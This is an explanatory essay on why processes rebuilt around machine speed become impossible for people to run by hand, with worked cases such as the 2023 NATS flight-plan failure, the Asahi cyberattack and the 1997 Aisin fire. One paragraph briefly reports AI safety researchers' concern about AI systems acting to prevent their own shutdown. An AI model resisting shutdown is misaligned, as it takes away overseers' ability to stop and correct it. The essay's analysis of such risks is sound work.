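# When Processes Rebuilt Around Machine Speed and Scale Can No Longer Be Run by Humans

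## What it means for humans to be unable to take a process back

When an organisation automates a process, it usually also changes the stock it keeps, the layout of its buildings, the number of people it employs or the deadlines it promises, because the machine's speed and scale make the old arrangements look wasteful. After enough of these changes, people may be unable to run the process without the machine, even if they have all the skills it used to require. Writers and engineers have described parts of this condition since the nineteenth century, mostly without a settled name for it. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because any plan to take work back from an AI system assumes that somebody could do the work afterwards.

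Supermarket checkouts are an everyday example. Before barcodes, staff stuck a price on every item, and the cashier keyed it into the till. A manager walked the aisles, counted the remaining stock and wrote out an order. With barcodes, a scanner reads a number and a computer looks up the price, so shops need only one label for each product on the shelf edge. The computer also counts every sale and can reorder goods automatically, which lets the shop carry many more products with a smaller storeroom and fewer staff.

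If the scanner and the computer stop, even a cashier with thirty years' experience finds no price on a tin of tomatoes, so someone has to walk to the shelf and look. At half a minute an item, a basket of forty items takes twenty minutes, where the scanner took two or three. The cashier is as good at the job as ever, but doing it by hand relied on price stickers, which the shop stopped using years ago.

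The shelf labels, the small storeroom and the thin staffing are co-adaptations, meaning changes around a machine that rely on its speed or scale. Reversion means running a process with human labour and judgement after removing the machine that ran it. Some organisations prepare for reversion by keeping a manual fallback, which consists of the procedures, equipment and trained staff needed to work without the machine. In a supermarket, that might be labelling guns, a price list printed each morning and a yearly rehearsal.

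### Removing the machine and nothing else

One can gauge how far co-adaptation has gone by imagining the machine replaced with as many competent people as the organisation could realistically find, with everything else left as it is. The result is a slowdown if all the work still gets done but later, reduced service if people can do only part of it, and a breakdown if the process cannot run at all.

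The question is whether competent people, in numbers an organisation could realistically find, could run the process with its surroundings unchanged. It assumes competence to set aside whether anyone remembers how to do the job. If the surroundings could change, the answer would trivially be yes, because people kept shops for centuries without scanners and could do so again if they rebuilt the shops.

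Taking away a bookkeeper's pocket calculator only slows the work down. Adding fifty figures by hand, then again as a check, might take ten minutes instead of one. But the invoices are still on the same desk, customers still expect them on the same Friday, and nobody else's work depends on how the bookkeeper got the total.

A lift is harder to do without, and how much harder depends on the building. In a three-storey building, its loss is a nuisance to most people and a serious barrier to a few. In a forty-storey tower, climbing to the top at a steady twenty seconds a floor takes more than thirteen minutes. Porters can carry parcels, and for a few floors they can carry a person. The lower offices would probably stay open and the upper ones would be mostly empty, which is reduced service. The building is the co-adaptation, since nobody would have put offices on the fortieth floor without a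 lift.

Whether people can take a process back also depends on what counts as "the machine." Attendants drove early lifts with a lever. If only a modern lift's automatic controls fail, a person could in principle drive it, but the car no longer has a lever.

If a card payment network broke down, people could not take over its work by hand. Normally, the shop's terminal sends a message through the shop's bank and the network to the customer's bank, which approves or refuses the payment within seconds. Shops once handled card payments on paper by pressing the card's raised numbers through carbon paper, telephoning for approval of large sums and sending the slips to their banks. Many banks now issue flat cards, and most shops threw the presses away long ago. If clerks approved payments by telephone instead, a network that carries 1,000 payments a second would need 120,000 of them on the line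 at any moment, at two minutes a call and before allowing for breaks and shifts. That is far past the throughput cliff, the point at which demand exceeds what the available people can do and the backlog grows until somebody cuts demand. More clerks would not fix the problem either, because the banks' ledgers accept only electronic messages in a set format. Customers could still pay with banknotes, but that is a different process.

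By the same test, the supermarket falls somewhere between the tower and the network. It could serve a few customers an hour if it had runners and a printed price list. If it had no list and its warehouse accepted only electronic orders, it would be better off closing.

### Rebuilding time

Given enough money and time, people could restore almost any process that people once ran, so describing them as "unable" to take a process back requires specifying a length of time. Rebuilding time is how long it would take to restore the stocks, staff, layout, partners and rules that human operation needs.

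Suppose the supermarket stocks 30,000 products and has twenty of each on the shelves, which makes 600,000 items to sticker. One person with a labelling gun might do 1,000 an hour, so the job would take 600 hours, or fifteen hours each for a staff of forty. That is two long days if the shop already has the guns. Other parts of the rebuilding would take longer, because the shop would need more cashiers, more storage and suppliers willing to take orders by telephone. If these jobs can be done at the same time, rebuilding takes as long as the slowest of them, but if each has to wait for the one before, the times add up.

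For practical purposes, a process is beyond human reach when rebuilding it would take longer than its users can wait. A town can manage for two days without one supermarket, but not for the years that a country would need to reissue its cards, equip its shops, train its clerks and settle who bears the loss when a paper slip turns out to be fraudulent. A manual fallback helps because the organisation has done some of the rebuilding in advance, though the fallback decays if nobody maintains it.

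### Skill loss, a single vendor and a machine that resists

Being unable to take a process back is easy to confuse with skill loss, the decline of people's ability to do a task they no longer practise. The most discussed recent example of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied nineteen experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. Late in 2021 the centres brought in software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. Under the rules of a wider trial, the software was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In unaided examinations, this rate fell from 28.4% (226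 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large fall for three months, but there are reasons for caution. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments. The centres took more people off their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, which might be regression to the mean. In the supplementary analysis, the doctors' rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, still below their unaided rate before it was introduced. If the software helps at all, that figure should be higher than the old one, and a change in the patients would explain the shortfall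 about as well as a change in the doctors. However, the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed thirteen endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%, and after adjustment for differences between patients, their last figure was indistinguishable from their first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish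 doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, and suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review that searched for direct evidence of clinicians losing skill to AI, found only the Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

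Either way, colonoscopy is not a process that humans have become unable to run. The patient, the camera and the appointment are the same as before, and if the software were switched off, an endoscopist from a hospital that never bought it could do the examination normally. Practice is the remedy for lost skill, but it would not help at the checkout, where the cashier has lost none. Organisations tend to face both problems together, so a successful retraining programme can give a false sense of security by fixing only the loss of skill.

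Dependence on one vendor is a separate problem from being unable to return a process to humans. The Polish centres used a detection system from Olympus, and the Norwegian ones used a system from Medtronic that works with most makes of endoscope. If one company withdrew its product, a clinic could buy the other's. That might be expensive, and the dependence can become lock-in, where an earlier choice persists because switching has become too costly or needs too many others to switch. But switching vendors only replaces one machine with another. Similarly, having five competing card networks frees a country from dependence on a single vendor but does not make it any more able to clear card payments by hand.

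Humans can also be unable to take a process back from a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. Researchers in AI safety worry about systems that might act to prevent their own shutdown, which is a problem at the moment of shutdown. Anyone can turn off a lift, which has no aims, and the trouble in the tower begins after it stops. The same trouble could follow from switching off an AI that tries to do exactly what its owners want, although people disagree about how much such an AI could do to prevent the trouble. A working off switch is still worth having, but it only guarantees that the machine will stop.

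### Butler, Wiener and Bainbridge

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving much as animals had and would one day rule the people who spent their lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that "the mischief is already done". Though partly a joke, the letter rightly suggests that people can lose the ability to go back without any machine doing anything hostile, and that they may find out only when somebody proposes going back.

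Butler tried something like the removal test. He imagined every animal in Great Britain dying while foreign trade stopped, and expected a fearful loss of human life. In the letter he used this to argue that machines would be just as badly off without people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional scholar instead supposes that all machines vanish in an instant, together with all knowledge of how to make them, and predicts that humans would be extinct in six weeks. Because the knowledge vanishes along with the machines, the reader cannot tell whether skill loss or co-adaptation would do the damage. The people of Erewhon then scrap all machinery less than 271 years old and get by well enough. Butler never explained why giving up some machines should be easy when giving up others would be ruinous.

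*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) helps explain why humans may be unable to take a process back. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people had dismissed Butler too quickly because they assumed humans could always interfere with what they build. Wiener replied that interference takes time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Wiener compared the human controller to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. In his industrial example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

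In that example, stopping the factory solves the problem. The owner's only mistake is to stop too late, and nobody is harmed when the factory closes. Wiener was concerned with people who do not know in time that they should intervene. He did not consider people who know they should but cannot stop the factory without causing harm, because hospitals and dairies now rely on a daily delivery of bottles that glassblowers could not match.

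Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) came closest to asking what happens when a person takes over an automated process. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes emergencies. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment, and this understanding takes time to form. On manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who takes over from a failed controller has no such preparation, and something has probably already gone wrong with the process. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

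She saw that the process matters as well as the operator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machinery can do it automatically, but an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. She wanted a reliable automatic response to these, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

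Her discussion, however, covers only the control room. She mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. The story is about morale, but it also shows that the plant could still run production manually. Her remedies, such as a period of hands-on control in each shift and practice on simulators, keep operators able to do this. They would not help a plant that had since cut its night shift to two people and promised its customers the machine's rate of output, and she did not work out how many operators it would take to keep up with demand by hand.

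## When manual capacity falls below demand

The number of operators needed, which Bainbridge did not work out, depends on two rates from queueing theory. The arrival rate, λ, is how many jobs come in each hour. The service rate, μ, is how many jobs the available people can finish in an hour. Without the machine, μ is the manual capacity, and what happens next depends mostly on whether λ is above or below it.

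A desk that can finish 60 jobs an hour can keep up with 50 arrivals an hour, though a queue sometimes forms because jobs arrive unevenly and vary in length. In the standard textbook model, which has one desk, random arrivals and widely varying job lengths, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of jobs the desk can finish per hour and λ is the number that arrive. That is 6 minutes at 50 arrivals an hour, 20 minutes at 57 and a full hour at 59. The average delay rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity, but while they stay below it, the delay is finite and all the work gets done.

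When 61 jobs an hour arrive at a desk that can handle 60, the wait grows without limit. The backlog increases by the arrival rate minus the service rate, λ − μ, every hour, so after t hours it stands at (λ − μ)t, and anyone who joins the queue then will wait (λ − μ)t/μ hours. After an eight-hour day, the desk is only eight jobs behind and the wait is eight minutes, so a process just past the throughput cliff can look healthy for days. When the missing machine worked ten times as fast as the people, the backlog becomes unmanageable within the first hour.

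After an outage of T hours, a restored machine that works at rate M clears the backlog at rate M − λ, so recovery takes (λ − μ)T/(M − λ) hours. Organisations tend to buy machines with little capacity beyond their demand, so M − λ is small and recovery can take much longer than the outage.

### Flight plans on 28 August 2023

The software that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, stopped working on a public holiday in August 2023, one of the busiest flying days of the year. A flight plan gives an aircraft's type, speed and route. Airlines send their plans to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which converts them to a common format and forwards the ones that concern the UK. The NATS software then extracts the British part of each route for the controllers' screens. Four outside experts investigated the failure for the Civil Aviation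 Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, and their *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out the cause and the numbers.

The flight plan that stopped the software was valid. It was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, with a waypoint coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Deauville in France has the same code. While searching for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, the software confused the two and placed the exit well before the entry. It then shut itself down to avoid sending controllers a nonsensical route. The backup ran the same code and received the same plan, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

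That left people to type plans in. NATS had seven terminals at its main centre in Swanwick, where operators could enter about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. The software handles 700 to 800 an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. NATS also had terminals at its Scottish centre, but had not trained anyone there to enter a complete plan. According to NATS, the process was mostly manual in the late 1990s and became largely automatic in 2004. By 2023, NATS had only enough terminals and operators to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

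If plans had kept arriving at 800 an hour, the backlog would have grown by 740 every hour. A plan that arrived one hour into the failure would have had 740 others ahead of it, which is more than twelve hours of typing. The software was out from 08:32 to 14:27, and by then about 4,400 plans would have been waiting. The typists could have cleared them in three days, provided that nobody filed a new plan in the meantime. With the software back at 900 an hour and demand still at 800, the job would have taken about 44 hours. (The software may be able to go faster than 900, which is only the most it normally has to do.)

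NATS did not let that backlog form, because a plan for a flight that should have left yesterday is useless. It had some time to act, since its system always holds processed plans for the next four hours. But stored plans go out of date as airlines change routes and departure times and aircraft fly faster or slower than planned. From 08:32 the stored plans became less accurate, and the operators spent most of their capacity correcting the plans of aircraft already in the air. NATS told the panel that after about two hours corrections are needed faster than operators can type them, so storing plans further ahead would not have postponed the restrictions.

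Eurocontrol restricts traffic by giving each aircraft a departure slot. At 11:00, two and a half hours into the failure, it began to limit UK airspace to 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of the traffic NATS expected. It cut the limit to 60 flights an hour at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Slots apply only to aircraft leaving airports in Europe and its neighbourhood, so flights from further away and aircraft already in the air kept arriving. The data for each of these flights also had to be kept up to date, which is probably why the final limit was half the nominal typing rate.

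Flights and flight plans are different units. If 360 flights an hour was three-quarters of demand, full demand was about 480, and many of the 800 plans an hour were presumably revisions to plans airlines had already filed. The hypothetical backlog of 4,400 plans would therefore have represented fewer than 4,400 flights.

Controllers kept every aircraft safe, and about three-quarters of the day's flights operated (5,592 of an expected 7,536, according to the news site BTW Media). NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03, but airlines still had to get stranded passengers home. If airlines fill 90% of their seats in late August and lose a quarter of one day's flights, the stranded passengers need 22.5% of a day's seats. Only 10% of seats are empty on each later day, so getting everyone home takes more than two days even if every empty seat is on the right route. NATS found that the backlog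 lasted the rest of the week. The regulator estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

### The price of a manual fallback

When the panel pressed NATS on why it could not enter flight plans faster by hand, NATS replied that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. At the typing speed of 28 August, 80% of the software's 800 plans an hour would need 75 terminals, 68 more than NATS had. That is about three new staff for each added terminal, but covering one desk day and night usually takes nearer five. The cost would therefore be higher unless NATS meant to leave many of the desks empty at night.

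Even at £10.75 million a year, the typists could be worth the money. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of that spending, so a fallback that prevented the whole loss would pay for itself if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. Before the failure, the software had run for just under five years and processed 15 million plans without causing a delay. One failure in five years is too little evidence to tell whether the true rate is one in five years or one in fifty. At one in five, a fallback like that would cost much less than the losses it prevented. NATS has since corrected the fault that caused this failure, which makes another less likely, but there may be other faults nobody has found.

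NATS also argued that entering so much data by hand would introduce more errors. This seems to me its stronger argument, because controllers use that data to keep aircraft apart.

If typists get one plan in a hundred wrong, a wrong route reaches the controllers every hour and forty minutes at 60 plans an hour, and every nine or ten minutes at 640. Airlines also rewrite their plans more often on a disrupted day, so the work grows just as people take it over. The panel accepted that a full manual substitute was not justified on grounds of either safety or cost.

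There is some reason to be suspicious of the estimate, because it came from NATS, which would have paid the typists, whereas airlines and passengers paid for the failure. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, according to BTW Media. But the panel had no such financial interest, and there were cheaper ways to shorten the outage. NATS first called the software's manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours into the outage. The manufacturer found the remedy within half an hour, and processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call. If NATS had called at 09:30 and the fix had taken as long, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, shortly after the first restrictions and more than an hour before the stored plans ran out. That is a little optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes by 12:39.

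NATS also estimated the cost of keeping its more specialised engineers on site at all hours. One of them had taken an hour and a half to get to Swanwick that morning. Round-the-clock cover would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel doubted that this was worth it all year round but saw a case for it in summer. Engineers seem a better use of similar money than the typists, since they can repair several systems and the typists could stand in for only one.

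The panel also asked NATS to look for ways, short of a full manual substitute, to keep more airspace open for longer. This was one of the last two of the panel's 34 recommendations to close. In its *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), the Civil Aviation Authority noted that NATS had reviewed its systems and created the post of Traffic Volume Manager, but it wanted more evidence. It also reported that airlines, airports and NATS had held a first joint exercise in February 2025 and planned to repeat it every year. After another NATS incident on 30 July 2025, the regulator judged that the company's response had avoided a repeat of 2023. It declared all 34 recommendations closed in its *Addendum* (2026), without publishing a new figure for manual capacity.

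### Wall Street in 1968

Manual capacity can also fall below demand because demand rises. In the 1960s, American brokers still settled share sales with paper. The seller's broker took a certificate out of a vault, a messenger carried it to the buyer's broker, and a clerk sent it to the company's transfer agent, who cancelled it and issued a new one in the buyer's name. The New York Stock Exchange traded an average of about 6 million shares a day in 1965 and 13 million in 1968. Brokers hired clerks as fast as they could, but certificates piled up, went missing or reached the wrong firm. By December 1968, brokers were late in delivering about $4 billion of securities.

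The exchange responded as NATS later would, by reducing incoming work. It shortened the trading day early in 1968, and from June it closed on Wednesdays for the rest of the year so that clerks could catch up. If daily volume had stayed the same, closing one day in five would have cut the week's work by a fifth, enough for any firm whose clerks could handle at least 80% of a normal day's trades. But some of Wednesday's trading moved to other days. On 13 June, the day after the first closure, the exchange traded more than 21 million shares, a record at the time.

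Many brokers survived 1968 but failed in the next two years. They had hired staff and bought computers to handle the boom, and when prices and trading fell, their commissions no longer covered the expense. Others had lost track of what they owed and to whom. By the end of 1970, more than a hundred of the exchange's member firms had merged or closed, and Congress had created a corporation to protect the customers of failed brokers.

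The lasting remedy was to stop moving the paper certificates. The exchange's central certificate service, started in 1968, became the Depository Trust Company in 1973. It holds the certificates in one place and records each change of ownership in its books. A clearing corporation, added in 1976, totals what each broker has bought and sold so that brokers settle only the difference.

Comparing the usual figures directly understates how far today's volumes are beyond what clerks could handle, because the 13 million figure from 1968 counts shares, while the clearing corporation counts transactions. If a typical trade in 1968 covered 250 shares, 13 million shares made only 52,000 trades. The clearing corporation has handled hundreds of millions of transactions on its busiest days, and 300 million transactions would be nearly 6,000 times the 1968 number of trades, compared with the 23-fold increase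 found by dividing 300 million by 13 million.

If a clerk could process 100 transactions a day, 300 million a day would take three million clerks. Nobody would need to hire that many, since most of these trades happen only because computers made small, rapid trading cheap, and many would stop without computers. But the lower volume would not make it any easier to return to manual processing, because the market's present size, its costs and the way its members do business all depend on the current volume, and the floor trading that once limited the pace has largely gone.

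### Asahi's telephone and fax orders

A brewer with too few clerks to process every order can still choose which to take first. On 29 September 2025, ransomware disabled the ordering and shipping systems of Asahi, Japan's largest brewer. Staff took orders in person, by telephone and by fax instead. Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack Cripples Asahi Operations, Lifts Rival Brewers* (2025) reported that on 12 November a company spokesperson put shipments at 10% of normal. But Mathieu's *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments* (2025) reported Asahi figures that put October beer sales at over 90% of the previous year's.

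The spokesperson did not say what the 10% measured, but it was almost certainly not the value of beer shipped. Asahi's beer sales for all of November were 75% to 80% of the previous year's. If shipments had run at 10% for the first twelve days, they would have had to run at roughly 120% of normal or more for the other eighteen, while the company was still working largely by hand.

Manual capacity could be measured in orders, because a clerk takes about as long to process a faxed order for one crate of a seasonal beer as one for a lorryload of Super Dry, Asahi's main brand. Suppose the clerks can process one order in ten and choose the largest. If those orders account for 90% of the beer, Asahi ships 10% of its orders and 90% of its volume.

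Asahi put its biggest products first. It resumed shipping its core beers on 2 October and had about 80% of its beer range back by the end of the month. Its soft-drinks business restarted a day later, but its October revenue was only about 60% of the previous year's, according to Just Drinks' *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack* (2025). Jiji Press' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025) attributed the slower recovery to the number of major soft-drink brands Asahi sells. Customers who wanted less common products fared worst. Convenience stores had plenty of Super Dry, while a Tokyo bar that relied on another Asahi beer, Maruefu, for 80% of its sales ran out within a week.

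October's sales also made Asahi's position look better than it was, because customers placed a surge of orders when shipments resumed. Just Drinks' *Asahi books another monthly sales decline* (2025) reported that Asahi blamed part of November's larger fall on the reaction to that surge. The company also struggled to ship year-end gift packs, which presumably go out in many small consignments.

Asahi's customers could go elsewhere, so its unfilled orders did not pile up as the flight plans would have. In October, Kirin's beer sales rose by as much as 19% and Sapporo's volume by 13%, according to Claims Journal's *Asahi's Cyber Woes See Rivals Tap Further into Japan Beer Market* (2025). Rivals also replaced Asahi's taps and glasses in bars, so some of that demand may never return to Asahi.

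### The Cook County courts

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, an attack took down the systems that hold case records and receive filings for the courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago. The courts mostly kept going. Henderson reported in *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* (2026) that clerks began accepting documents only on paper and in person, but hearings went ahead on schedule. A lawyer interviewed for Focal News' *Cook County Court Records Outage Drags Into Fourth Day* (2026), who had practised long enough to remember filing on paper, had expected mayhem and found "business as usual". Another lawyer said that the judges did not know which cases were up or what had already happened in them.

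Part of the explanation is that the judge is the slow step. A hearing takes about as long with the computers off as with them on, because the computers only move documents to and from it. In flight plan processing, by contrast, the software did the slow step, at thirteen times the typists' speed. Without a daily count of filings, it is impossible to say how close the Cook County clerks came to the limit of what they could process by hand.

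Court papers also remain usable if they wait a few days, whereas flight plans do not. Courts can extend many of their own deadlines, but NATS had no similar power over aircraft already crossing the Atlantic. When a security incident cut Kansas courts off from their systems in October 2023, the state's Supreme Court declared the clerks' offices inaccessible for electronic filing, a step that can extend certain deadlines, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court issues order in response to network* (2023). The courts continued to accept filings on paper and, where no payment was due, by fax.

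Lawyers could also switch to paper, since they needed only a printer and someone to walk to the courthouse. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Cook Circuit Court eFiling to be down for several days* (2021) describes an earlier planned shutdown during which several divisions took filings in person. In early December 2026, the Clerk of the Circuit Court of Cook County announced that the case-record system was working again for court staff, but electronic filing remained offline.

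Paper filing creates a backlog, because clerks eventually have to enter every document into the computer. In Kansas, one county's clerk received more than 23,000 documents in the three and a half months after the incident. At five minutes each, entering them would take about 1,900 hours, or a year's work for one person, and new filings kept arriving. According to Douglas County District Court's *District Court Clerk's Office announces changes to public hours* (2024), the office decided to close to the public from three to five every weekday afternoon in February 2024 so its staff could catch up.

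## Just-in-time supply chains and the loss of buffers

NATS could draw on four hours of stored flight plans when its software failed in 2023, and the Kansas courts could let paper pile up for months. Both had a buffer, meaning stock, time or spare capacity that keeps a process going when something upstream stops. Factories used to have large buffers too, but over the past seventy years manufacturers have deliberately removed most of them, because stock costs money and hides mistakes. If a machine fails in a factory without stock, people have very little time to take over its work before everything downstream stops.

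### Cards, small lots and Little's law

In older factories, each department made parts to a central forecast and passed them on whether or not the next department needed them yet. Under just-in-time production, which the engineer Taiichi Ohno and others developed at Toyota after the Second World War, a department makes parts only after the next one has used some. Ohno took the idea from American supermarkets, where staff refill a shelf once customers have emptied it.

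The signal to make more is usually a kanban, a card that travels with a container of parts. Suppose each container holds 20 brake valves. When an assembly worker takes the first valve from a container, they drop the container's card in a box. Somebody carries the cards back to the valve department, which makes 20 valves for each card and no others. With ten cards in circulation, there are never more than ten full containers, or 200 valves, between the two departments. A manager can reduce stock by removing a card. The system doesn't require a computer, although many firms now send the signals electronically.

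The method also depends on small lots. If a press takes four hours to switch from stamping doors to stamping bonnets, it makes sense to stamp thousands of doors first and store them. Toyota cut the changeover on its large presses from hours to minutes around 1970, so it could stamp a few hundred parts at a time. If the next department uses parts at a steady rate, the stock from each lot averages half the lot's size, so cutting lots to a tenth of their size also cuts that stock to a tenth.

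Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of parts in a store to how long they stay there: L = λW. L is the average number of parts in the store, λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days each part stays. The law holds however irregular the deliveries are, as long as the store is not steadily filling or emptying. Suppose a plant runs round the clock and builds 1,000 cars a day, each with a set of seats costing £1,000. If a set waits two days before it is fitted, the plant holds 2,000 sets worth £2 million. If the wait is four hours, it holds 167 sets worth £167,000.

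W also determines how long a defect stays hidden. If a worn tool starts to put a bolt hole in the wrong place, and the plant uses parts in the order they arrive, nobody tries to fit a bad part until the good ones ahead of it are used up. By then the supplier has made 2,000 bad sets if there are two days of stock, but 167 if there are four hours. With four hours of stock, the worker who fitted the tool is probably still on shift and can remember what happened.

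But if deliveries stop, the stock lasts L/λ days, which equals W. Cutting the wait from two days to four hours reduces the money tied up and the number of hidden defects by a factor of twelve, and also the time the plant can run without its supplier.

### What safety stock covers

Firms do keep some stock against bad luck, and they usually calculate it like this:

Safety stock = z√(τs² + d²v²)

Here d is the average number of parts the plant uses per day, and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how much daily use varies. τ is the average number of days from order to arrival, and v is its standard deviation. The multiplier z depends on how often the firm will tolerate running out. If the variations follow a bell curve, stock lasts until the next delivery 99% of the time when z = 2.33 and 99.9% of the time when z = 3.09.

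Suppose the plant uses 1,000 sets of seats a day, give or take 50, and a delivery takes a quarter of a day, give or take 0.05 of a day (72 minutes). At 99.9%, the formula gives 173 sets, or just over four hours of production.

The values of s and v come from records of ordinary weeks, which rarely include a fire. Adding a fire that makes one delivery in 10,000 arrive three days late raises the formula's result only from about 4.1 hours to 4.7, because a standard deviation averages the rare delay over thousands of ordinary deliveries. Baudin (2020), a manufacturing consultant, points out that this matches the intent of Toyota's system, which holds enough stock for icy roads and minor stoppages but not for floods or pandemics.

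### Survival time and recovery time

Two lengths of time are useful to compare in a disaster, and MIT News describes both in an account of work by the supply chain researcher David Simchi-Levi. Time-to-survive is the longest that supply can keep matching demand after a disruption, and time-to-recover is how long the failed site takes to return to full function. For a single part, time-to-survive is the stock divided by the rate of use. If time-to-recover is longer, the lost output is the difference between the two multiplied by the normal rate of production. Time-to-recover is different from rebuilding time, which is how long a return to human operation takes.

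If the plant has four hours of seats in stock and its supplier's machine takes three days to repair, the plant loses 68 hours of production, or about 2,830 cars.

Now suppose the supplier's staff can make seats by hand at 20% of the rate the plant needs. The stock falls at 80% of the normal rate, so it lasts 4/0.8 = 5 hours instead of 4. After that, the plant can build at most 200 cars a day, and over the three days it still loses about 2,230. With five days of stock and no manual work, it loses no cars and has two days of seats left when the machine restarts.

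To get through the three-day repair without losing output, workers must be able to meet at least 1 − (survival time ÷ recovery time) of demand by hand. With four hours of stock that share is 94%, so they would have to be almost as fast as the machine. With one day of stock it is 67%, and with two days 33%. The same workers might therefore be a good fallback in a factory with two days of stock and nearly useless after it cuts its stock to four hours.

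### The Aisin fire

On Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the lines at an Aisin Seiki factory in Kariya, Japan, that made a brake valve used in nearly every Toyota. Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, reconstructed what followed from interviews at six of the companies involved. The factory made 32,500 valves a day for Toyota and several other carmakers. Replacing its special-purpose machines could take months, and the stock of valves would last about two days. (CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire* mentions only a few hours' worth, perhaps counting just the valves at Toyota's own plants.) Toyota closed 20 of its group's 30 assembly lines on Monday and almost all the rest on Tuesday and Wednesday.

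Aisin faxed its drawings to any firm that might help, and 62 responded. Most had never made the valve, including Brother, a sewing-machine maker. Without Aisin's equipment, they used machining centres, machine tools that an operator can program to cut many shapes, which were much slower and needed far more labour. Denso, a large parts maker, used about 40 machining centres to make 2,200 valves a day, while Taiho Kogyo used 50 to make 2,000. At those rates, replacing Aisin's output would have taken 600 to 800 machining centres.

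Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, began volume production of the valves on the Tuesday. The first assembly plants reopened on Thursday, and by the following Monday the whole group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day. A week after that, Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves, and it did not reach 60% until mid-March. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, equal to four and a half days at its planned rate of 15,500 a day, but later made up most of them with overtime.

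This is close to a successful reversion, except that the people who took over from specialised machines needed hundreds of other machines to do it. Those were available because the suppliers had general-purpose tools and because some of their other work had stopped along with Toyota's lines. The group had removed its stock of valves but still had a lot of spare capacity, spread over many firms that had never thought of it as a reserve for Aisin.

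Isuzu also used Aisin's valves but did not have to stop production, because it had five days' stock and could switch to building models that used a different valve.

### Do lean firms recover faster?

Nishiguchi and Beaudet argued that just-in-time production, which many outsiders blamed for the crisis, teaches a firm and its suppliers how to handle a large crisis. Their reasoning was that with so little stock, every small fault becomes a minor crisis that workers have to solve at once, which gives them years of practice. After the fire, Denso's engineers solved one production problem after another and Aisin circulated the solutions. Toyota's own workshop cut the time to machine a valve from over two minutes to 80 seconds within weeks. None of the firms Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed was considering giving up just-in-time.

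They are probably right that the skill was real and that Toyota's methods helped build it. There is less evidence that lean firms in general recover faster, since the study covers one recovery and does not compare it with recoveries at firms that held more stock. Suppliers also had strong reasons to help, because they lost money every day that Toyota stayed shut and wanted its future business. One of the workshops that made valves had six staff, three of them part-time, and made its own drills, which looks more like old-fashioned craft than lean production.

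The argument also applies only to recovery time. Knowing a process well shortens recovery but doesn't extend how long a firm can survive a disruption, so a firm could have both the skill and the stock. How much skill can shorten a recovery depends on the part. Dozens of firms could make a brake valve from a drawing, but a microchip goes through hundreds of steps over several months, in a factory whose machines already run day and night.

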